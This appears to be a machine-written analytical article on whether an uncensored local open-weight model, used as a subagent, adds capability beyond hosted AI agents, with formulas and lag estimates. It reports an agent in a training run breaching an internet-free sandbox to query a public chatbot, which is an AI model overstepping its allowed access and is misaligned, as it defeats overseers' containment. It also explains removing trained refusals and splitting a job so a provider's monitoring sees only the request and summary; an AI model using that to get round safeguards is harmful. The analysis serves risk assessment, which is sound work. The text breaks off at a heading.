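# Does a locally run uncensored subagent add real capability? Measuring the lag between open-weight and closed models

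## Subagents, local models and the safeguards that do not reach them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can do a job in steps, reading files, running programs and using the results to choose the next step. The most capable agents run on models available only through an online service operated by the developer or a partner, and the operator limits what the agent will do for a user. Agents can hand parts of a job to other models, which could include one that somebody has downloaded, altered so that it no longer refuses requests, and set up on a private machine where the operator's limits do not apply.

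The limits may still have value, because the downloaded model is usually weaker than the hosted agent, and much of the work a person might give the downloaded model is work the hosted agent would have done anyway. How much the arrangement adds has to be measured, and some of the measurements are much better than others.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as capturing what a model has learned during a very resource-intensive training process. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

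Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of an international review of AI safety research, describe a scale of how much access developers give to their models. At the restrictive end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people use through an application such as a chatbot, then models that programmers can call from their own software (such as Anthropic's Claude 4), and then models that customers can also adapt through the provider's service (such as OpenAI's GPT-5). In all of these arrangements the provider keeps the weights, and users send requests and receive outputs. Here, a closed model is one that people can reach only through its developer's or a partner's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

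People often call such models "open source", although most developers withhold the training code and data that the term would normally cover, so outsiders cannot rebuild the models from scratch. This hardly matters here, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it. Licences also matter less than one might expect. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers often cannot enforce the terms they attach to a download, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

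Running a model locally means loading its weights onto hardware that the user owns or rents and controls, wherever that hardware is, with no model provider monitoring the exchange. For example, someone who downloads the weights of DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro and runs them on a rented server is using a local model, while someone who buys access to V4-Pro from DeepSeek is using a hosted model that the company runs.

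Most reasons for running a model locally are ordinary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several: no data goes back to a provider, the user can adapt the model to a specific task, and nobody can change or retire it while a project depends on it. But local models vary enormously in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times larger than others. The best open-weight model may therefore be very different from the one that fits on a given person's computer.

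### How an agent hands out work

A coordinating agent plans a job and gives parts of it to other models or agents, called subagents. Programmers already work this way every day. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of AI tools, quotes an example from OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding agent, in which a programmer wants to know why an application's settings window fails to save. One subagent reproduces the fault in a browser, another traces the code responsible, and a third writes the smallest fix that works once the others have found the cause.

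The coordinating agent writes the code-tracing subagent a task in ordinary language, such as "find what runs when the user presses Save, and report where it goes wrong". The subagent starts with that task, a standing set of instructions called a system prompt, and whatever tools the programmer has allowed it. It has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. It may read dozens of files and follow several false leads before it sends back a short summary and the coordinating agent carries on. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says a subagent "takes a task, does the work, and returns only the result".

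This design is unrelated to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a session becomes less reliable when exploration notes, test logs and error reports fill the main conversation and bury the requirements and decisions. Moving that material to subagents keeps the main thread short, and the subagents can work at the same time where their tasks allow it.

Subagents do not all have to run on the same model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the programmer defines a subagent in a short text file. According to Anthropic, the file contains a name, a description, a set of tools, a model and a system prompt. Codex also lets users assign a particular model to each subagent, such as a faster one for simple work. The coordinating agent and the subagent exchange text, so in principle any model that can read a task and return a usable answer can fill the role, including one on the programmer's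 own machine. If a local model is good enough at tracing code, the settings window still gets repaired, but otherwise the coordinating agent receives a wrong or useless summary and has to detect the problem.

### Two kinds of safeguard

Model-level safeguards are refusals and other limits that developers train into the model itself. Developers commonly have human evaluators rate a model's answers, then train the model on the ratings. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with requests designed to draw out harmful behaviour, then train it to resist them. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

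System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content), monitoring of how people use the service, identity checks and bans. A provider that spots a problem can log it, block the answer or close the account. Providers use both kinds of safeguard together because each sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update on technical safeguards, reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. So even hosted models are only partly protected, and what the services refuse in practice has to be examined separately.

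System-level safeguards such as classifiers, monitoring staff and lists of banned accounts are part of the developer's service, so they do not cover a model that someone downloads and runs locally. AISI says these measures require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

Safeguards trained into a model come with its weights, but anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove trained refusals. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights, and Bengio and colleagues agree that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless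 purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

For some tasks the alteration may hardly be necessary. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyberattack skills, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code.

Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge, so developers have one safeguard that might still work after a download, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can be ten times more effective at resisting later harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. OpenAI applied some protective techniques of this general kind to gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions deliberately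 retrained for harm stayed below its high-capability thresholds. This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and researchers still have trouble testing reliably how well such protections hold up.

The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues suggests that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Filtering is awkward for coding because the skill needed to trace a fault in a settings window is also a large part of what an attacker needs to find a way into someone else's system. A model developer who filtered out that skill would have little left to offer programmers.

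After release, a provider that discovers a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards can fix it for every user at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model from its own pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers. Motivated misusers can find a copy elsewhere or already have one. Researchers are trying to mark weights so that investigators could trace altered copies, but they have not yet found marks that reliably survive modification.

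The same would hold for a closed model if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

The coordinating agent's safeguards still apply. If that agent is a hosted model, its provider can screen the task it writes and the summary that comes back, but cannot see what the local subagent did in between. In the settings-window job, the provider sees a request to trace some code and a paragraph about the fault, while the dozens of files and the false leads stay on the programmer's machine. If someone split a dangerous job this way, the provider could still run its classifiers on the request and the summary, unless the person kept that part of the work away from the hosted agent.

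### Who brings in the uncensored model

A hosted agent could end up using an uncensored model because a person connects the model or because the agent turns to it unprompted. These two cases need different evidence, and so far there is much more evidence for the first.

The parts needed to attach a modified open-weight model to a hosted agent already exist. Willison found the subagent pattern widely supported in coding agents by March 2026, and the choice of model is a routine setting in at least two of the main products. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models already modified to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. In one well-documented harm, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that people will use modified models for serious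 crimes, but not how many have attached one to a hosted agent or what they gained by it, since an image generator can do that damage without a coordinating agent.

The line between the two cases is a little blurred in ordinary use. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can delegate a task without being asked if the task matches a subagent's description. A programmer sets up the code-tracing subagent once, and the agent then decides when to use it. If the programmer chose an uncensored model for the subagent, its use still counts as the programmer's doing, even though the agent made each call. The agent acts unprompted only when it finds or sets up such a model itself, without anyone having offered it one.

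At least one agent has recently consulted an outside model that nobody had given it. OpenAI disclosed that on 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, one of them asking for the capital of France (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*; Hindustan Times, *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*). This is evidence that an agent may use another model without permission. It is weak evidence about uncensored models, because the agent used somebody else's public service and any hosted model would have answered the query about France.

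Prevention depends heavily on who connected the two models. A provider can ban a person, but if an agent goes looking for a model without refusals, the provider's own training and containment have failed. Who connected them matters much less for capability, because the same two models working on the same task should get about equally far either way. In repairing the settings window, the pair gets no further than the hosted agent would have alone, since no provider objects to that work. It is harder to say what the pair adds on jobs the hosted agent refuses, because the local model, which trails the best closed models by some months, may or may not be able to do them.

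## Stating the test: when a weaker model without safeguards adds something

What a local uncensored model adds depends on what a person could already get without it. For any one task, three success rates matter:

- F, the rate of the best closed model with its safeguards off
- S, the rate a person can get from hosted services with their safeguards on
- U, the rate of the local uncensored model

Someone with both options can use whichever works better, and so succeeds at the larger of S and U. Without the local model they succeed at S. The local model adds the difference, or nothing if it is the weaker option:

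added capability = max(0, U − S)

The formula is this reference's own simplification, not an established measure. F does not appear in it, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is not enough to determine whether a local model adds capability. A local model with half the success rate of the best closed model may add a great deal if hosted services refuse the task, but even one that nearly matches the best closed model adds nothing if hosted services don't refuse.

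### Three kinds of task

Providers allow most tasks, and for these S is about equal to F and U is usually lower. If a hosted agent repairs the faulty settings window nine times in ten and a local model does so six times in ten, the local model adds nothing to the success rate. The programmer may still prefer it because it costs less, keeps the code private or can run all night without hitting a usage limit. A criminal may value the same things, especially for work such as fraud, where volume matters more than quality. The success rate on a single task does not measure these advantages.

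When providers block a task that the local model can do, S is close to zero and the local model adds nearly all of U. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Developers of closed image generators can enforce rules against it, while users of open-weight generators easily get around them and can adapt the models to depict a particular person.

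The local model can't do some of the blocked tasks either. For these tasks, U and S are both near zero, so the local model adds nothing yet, though the next open-weight release could change that.

S is the person's success rate with the hosted service that gets them furthest, which may not be the one with the best model. If the leading service refuses, S is the success rate with a weaker service that has looser rules. Search engines and ordinary software belong in the comparison too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that anyone can already find this information on the internet. If ordinary tools get a person further than hosted models do, the success rate with those tools should replace S.

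### Leaky safeguards

Few safeguards stop every attempt. Suppose that a share q of attempts gets through, and that those attempts succeed as often as they would with no safeguards at all. Then S = qF, and the local model adds something only if U is greater than qF. Dividing both sides by F gives the condition

U/F > q

The local model adds capability only if its ability, as a fraction of the best model's, is greater than the fraction of attempts that the safeguards let through.

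If F = 0.8 and U = 0.4, then U/F is 0.5. When one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, S is 0.08 and the local model adds 0.32. When six in ten do, S is 0.48, and a person does better by persisting with the hosted service. The table also includes the two extremes and, for comparison, a much weaker local model.

| Share of attempts that get through (q) | S when F = 0.8 | Added when U = 0.4 | Added when U = 0.05 |
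|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (task not blocked) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0 (task fully blocked) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The weaker model adds something only when the hosted model's safeguards are almost perfect. Improving those safeguards therefore increases what a local model adds, even if the local model stays the same.

Any figure for q depends on how many tries the tester allowed. If each try has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, ten tries give a 65% chance that at least one does. If F and U are the shares of a set of tasks that each model can do at all, repetition doesn't help the local model, and ten free tries would be enough to remove its advantage in the example. Bengio and colleagues reported roughly even odds for ten attempts. If those odds applied here, q would be about 0.5, which is the break-even point.

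Two things have the opposite effect. A provider can close an account after a few suspicious requests, which limits the number of tries. People also often have to disguise a request to get it past a safeguard, which may make the answer worse, so that S falls below qF. It is therefore central to measure what hosted services refuse in practice, which a single refusal rate will not capture.

### When the capability arrives

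Suppose a closed model first reaches some level on a blocked task at date t. The capability lag, L, is the time an open-weight model takes to reach the same level. The capability becomes available without safeguards at about t + L. On the general capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, though the lag on dangerous tasks may differ.

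The lag begins when a closed model can do the task, even if the public never gets to use that model. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Withholding a model keeps S low but does not stop other developers from reaching the same level later and publishing their weights.

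L also depends on when those developers choose to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered broader access through a hosted service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each of these steps lengthens L a little.

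If the task stays fixed while both kinds of model keep improving, F and U both approach 1, S approaches q, and the added capability approaches 1 − q, which doesn't depend on the lag L. If safeguards let through one attempt in ten, the local model ends up adding 0.9 whether L is two months or two years. If providers never block the task, it ends up adding nothing. So the lag affects when a local model adds a capability, but whether it eventually adds one depends on whether providers block the task.

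This assumes that q stays constant. If a provider tightens its safeguards, S falls and the local model adds more. Relaxing them has the opposite effect.

When success is partial, a local model also starts to add something before t + L. With F = 0.8 and q = 0.1, it does so once U passes 0.08, well before it matches the closed model. With q = 0.6, U has to pass 0.48. For a harm that needs only one success in many attempts, the earlier date may be the relevant one.

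### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

So far the person has picked the better of two models. A coordinating agent can use both on one job, and the pair's success rate, P, may be higher than either model's alone. There are two ways to measure the pair's gain, and they can give very different results.

P − S compares the pair with the hosted agent alone, and P − U compares it with the local model alone. For example, a job might have five steps that must all succeed. The hosted agent refuses one step and completes each of the others 95% of the time. The local model refuses none and completes each step 70% of the time.

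- The hosted agent alone never finishes, so S = 0.
- The local model alone finishes about 17% of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself five times).
- The pair, with the hosted agent doing four steps and the local model the refused one, finishes about 57% of the time.

The pair scores 57 points more than the hosted agent alone. The person could have gained 17 of those points by using the local model alone, so delegation contributes the other 40. In symbols, P − S = (U − S) + (P − U), and only P − U isolates what delegation contributes.

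If a hosted agent refuses a job and then completes it with the help of an uncensored subagent, the demonstration establishes P − S, but the local model might have done the whole job unaided. To check this, a tester has to give the local model the same tools and token budget and let it do its own planning.

The example favours the pair because it assumes that the hosted agent doesn't recognise the four permitted steps as parts of a job it would refuse, and that nothing gets lost when the two models exchange tasks and summaries. If the agent does recognise the job and stops, the person is left with U. If the local model can't do the refused step at all, P is zero however good the coordinating agent is. The size of P − U with real models has to be measured, but someone who can always fall back on either model alone will gain at least max(0, U − S).

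The two differences also matter to different people. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what people could do with them that they couldn't before, which is closer to P − S. A provider deciding how hard to look for dangerous jobs that users have split up needs to know P − U, which is what its service adds for someone who already has the weights.

The starting point is different if an agent brings in the uncensored model unprompted. An agent that no longer follows its own trained refusals already has something close to F, so a weaker subagent adds little unless a classifier still blocks the agent's own output. The published methods offer little help with this case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an estimate of the risk without language models, but no such baseline exists when the danger is losing control of the AI itself. Tse and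 colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

### Whose success rate counts as U

A local model's success rate depends on how much skill and computing power someone puts into it. Tse and colleagues, of Z.AI and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it with further training. They would judge a closed model as its provider deploys it, with refusals and monitoring in place. This amounts to comparing U with S.

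They conclude that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. For example, using the numbers above, a closed model that succeeds 80% of the time behind safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten gives the public a success rate of 8%, while an open-weight model half as capable gives it 40%. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has accepted a stricter standard for its own products, at least formally.

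Another of their recommendations fits the test less well. They would evaluate models according to their distance from the closed frontier, testing those ahead of it most intensively and applying only light measures to those well below it. But that distance compares U with F. In the worked example, the open-weight model is far behind and still adds 0.32 because hosted services block the task. Their separate limits on dangerous capabilities would catch some models like this, but a developer who considered only distance could miss one.

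The well-resourced actor is also the worst case. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools others have made, from skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a model thoroughly, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users get a model that doesn't refuse, but not the hardware or skill to build an agent around it, and the largest open-weight models need a lot of both. So an ordinary user's U will probably stay below a professional team's.

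Zhang finds that developers often leave such assumptions unstated and proposes that, before testing, they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker with a year may get very different results from the same weights than one with a weekend.

Developers seldom test for the worst case. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria they propose, and most met none. Testing a model as released gives only a lower bound on what someone could get out of it, so many published scores probably understate U.

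### Marginal risk, and what it can hide

The test is a narrow version of an older idea, marginal risk, which is the extra risk a model creates compared with what people could do without it. In the first edition of their review, in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open AI models this way.

Kapoor and colleagues set out the analysis in six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete.

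The fourth step is closest to U − S. Kapoor and colleagues allow an analyst to compare an open release with a closed model offered through an online service, but warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail. The leak rate q measures how often they fail.

Their remaining steps cover factors that a success rate doesn't measure. A local model may write fraudulent emails that a hosted one would refuse to write, but an email filter can still catch them. Added capability leads to added harm only if it also gets past the defences. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They also doubted that providers of closed models could reliably tell an attacker's search from a defender's. If providers can't, q is high. Models have since become much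 better at finding software flaws, so the judgement needs checking against newer evidence.

Critics object that marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. The first is a world without modern AI, for example one with the technology of 2023. The second includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves up with every release. If each new model adds five percentage points to an attacker's success rate, each looks like a minor change from the last, but after eight models the rate has risen by forty points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

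The comparison can mislead even without a long series of releases. A comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them already make a disaster 96% likely. The third raises the figure to 99.2%, so its marginal contribution is about three percentage points, even though it is 80% likely to cause a disaster on its own.

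Some companies use a moving baseline in their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes provisions that let a developer weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company cite risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment. If several companies reason like this, each can cite another to justify weakening its protections, and protections can fall across the industry.

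The formula max(0, U − S) has the same weakness. Suppose hosted services relax their safeguards and q rises from 0.1 to 0.6, while F stays at 0.8 and U at 0.4. The capability the local model adds falls from 0.32 to zero, even though an attacker's best success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.48.

The objection is right about the number's limits, but what a subagent adds is a difference, and a total would not measure it. A small difference still does not prove that the total risk is acceptable, so marginal risk should not be the only measure. There is good reason to include it, since GovAI considers it a generally sensible measure and notes that it is easier to estimate than absolute risk.

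The remedy is to report the larger of S and U as well as the difference between them, and to compare the larger one with a fixed baseline. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using standard tools such as internet search as the baseline. They reject comparison with every available model because poorly protected ones are already widespread. If a person with standard tools succeeds 2% of the time, relaxing the safeguards in the example raises the gain from AI from 38 to 46 percentage points, even though the local model no longer adds anything.

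## How far open-weight models trail on general and agentic work

A blocked capability becomes available without safeguards at date t + L, where L is the lag between closed and open-weight models. Estimates of L for general and agentic work range from about two months to about ten. The lag has changed over time, but much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

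### Counting the months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scores as well, and count the months between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That makes the lag about six months. However, each comparison gives only one figure, and two models seldom have the same strengths.

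Another method measures the lag at several score levels on one benchmark, for example every five percentage points. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several levels on various benchmarks, and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed some of the same ones, so each of those gaps lasted 4.3 months. This method works only if someone has tested every model that might have passed a level first, and often no one has.

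Individual benchmarks also wear out. On one set of school competition problems GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, which leaves almost no room for a difference to show. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a single scale. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model succeeds with probability

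pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI took results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and estimated the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit those results. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Because CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, it can compare models that were not all run on the same tests.

On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Suppose a closed model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. A model 400 points below it has odds of 0.4 to 1 and succeeds 29% of the time. Someone who knows F and the gap in points can therefore estimate U, as long as the task is typical of those in the benchmarks. The estimate will be poor for a model that is much better at some kinds of work than others, because the scale gives each model a single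 ability score.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the lag for each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. On a strict comparison, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times on random samples of the data. It treats a closed model as matched if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is small enough that Kimi K2.6 might count as matching it, which would make the lag shorter.

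Under this method, the lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Averaging over all days therefore gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days, as the other two methods do.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these methods measure the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model matches. When a closed model has just reached a dangerous level, someone judging the risk usually wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to reach it too, but nobody can measure that lag until the open-weight model has caught up.

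If the lag stays constant, both questions have the same answer. If it is growing, the backward-looking figure is too low, because it only counts gaps that have already closed, and some of the longest are still open. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post about WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives an example. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the benchmark. Eleven months after OpenAI released its first o1 model, none had matched it, so a list of finished gaps would have left out the o1 gap.

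When a gap between models has not yet closed, researchers could count its length so far as a minimum, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients still alive at the end of a trial. Without that correction, adding a backward-looking lag to t gives a date that is too early when the gap is widening and too late when it is narrowing.

### Results on broad sets of tests

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch plotted the best open-weight score and the best overall score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. It again ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so it counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

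Open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 7 index points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Zero is a plausible lower end because the gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened that September when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for January to 28 May 2026, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. The apparent small increase since 2025 may not be real, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. Epoch also reports that the lag would be six months if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with, so the treatment of near-ties changes the estimate by more than the apparent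 increase since 2025.

A separate analysis in 2026 covered 17 benchmarks and timed about 110 threshold crossings. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Because the groups share no benchmarks, their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real.

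Developers reported some of the older scores in that analysis themselves, and many benchmarks lacked scores for some important models. For each crossing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have crossed first, and the researchers sometimes overruled it to include more data.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, the era's first closed model, in 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

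Three eras are weak evidence that the lag has halved, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally consider it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their agent benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measuring only from the first model of an era also leaves out the closed models that followed. Their six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is more useful here because it agrees with CAISI's comparison, which used different tests.

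### Agentic work

A model that answers questions well may still struggle as an agent, which has to carry a task through many steps. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model answered 83.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 4, which was over five months older. But on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported bugs in real software, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2%, behind Opus 4's 66.7%.

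CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. On the same science questions it scored 91.4%, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. In PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about two months older, scored 43.8%, so GLM-5.2 showed no improvement over it on this test.

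Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly less capable on PortBench than even Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore more than four months behind on this kind of work when it came out, though how much more is unclear. The Decoder reports that in tool-use tests, GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas but fell well behind it on Tool-Decathlon.

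METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

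METR last added an open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 19 November 2025. Every model it added after that, up to May 2026, was closed. Secondary accounts put Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at a little under an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GPT-5, three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

These figures are now hard to update. METR (2026) describes a new task suite that has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and that changed the estimates for models METR had already tested. A forum user, louismegatron, points out that the new suite has no results for Chinese models. The best-known measure of long agentic work therefore has no figure for the open-weight models that now matter most. METR says that it can't cover every release and that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

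### Which way the errors run

Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or failing to remove the benchmark's questions from the training data, raises its score more than its real ability. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and considers it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public ones. If so, the lag measured on public benchmarks is too short.

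On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose for the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched the first o1 model in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1's release. The updated R1 did not match o1 on WeirdML, and no other open-weight model had done so three months later.

Private benchmarks can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to store no data. METR requires this for its private tasks. If the host sets up the model slightly wrong, the model scores below its real ability, and such faults are hard to detect. CAISI avoided this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores.

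Some closed developers may also have had an advantage on private tests. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Testers had also partly exposed questions from the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks by running them through companies' services. If closed models' scores were inflated, those models would appear to cross thresholds earlier than they really did, which would again make the lag look longer.

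Elicitation can also affect the measured lag. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI recommends. A tester who puts less effort into eliciting open-weight models than closed ones will overstate the lag.

Developers of closed models often finish a model months before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related model Fable. Measuring the lag from a closed model's public release therefore understates it. Delays in publishing open-weight models don't cause this error because the measured lag already includes them.

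Luck also makes the lag look too long. Scores vary from run to run, and the first model past a threshold is more likely than most to have had a good run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck. Leaving out a strong open-weight model exaggerates the lag too. In October 2025 Epoch lacked enough results to score some new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had no index score in Epoch's May 2026 data.

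These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Training to the test is probably the largest error for coding and agentic work, because PortBench shows a wide gap that poor hosting cannot explain. For the open-weight models of mid-2026, a lag of at least six months on such work is more believable than a lag of four.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

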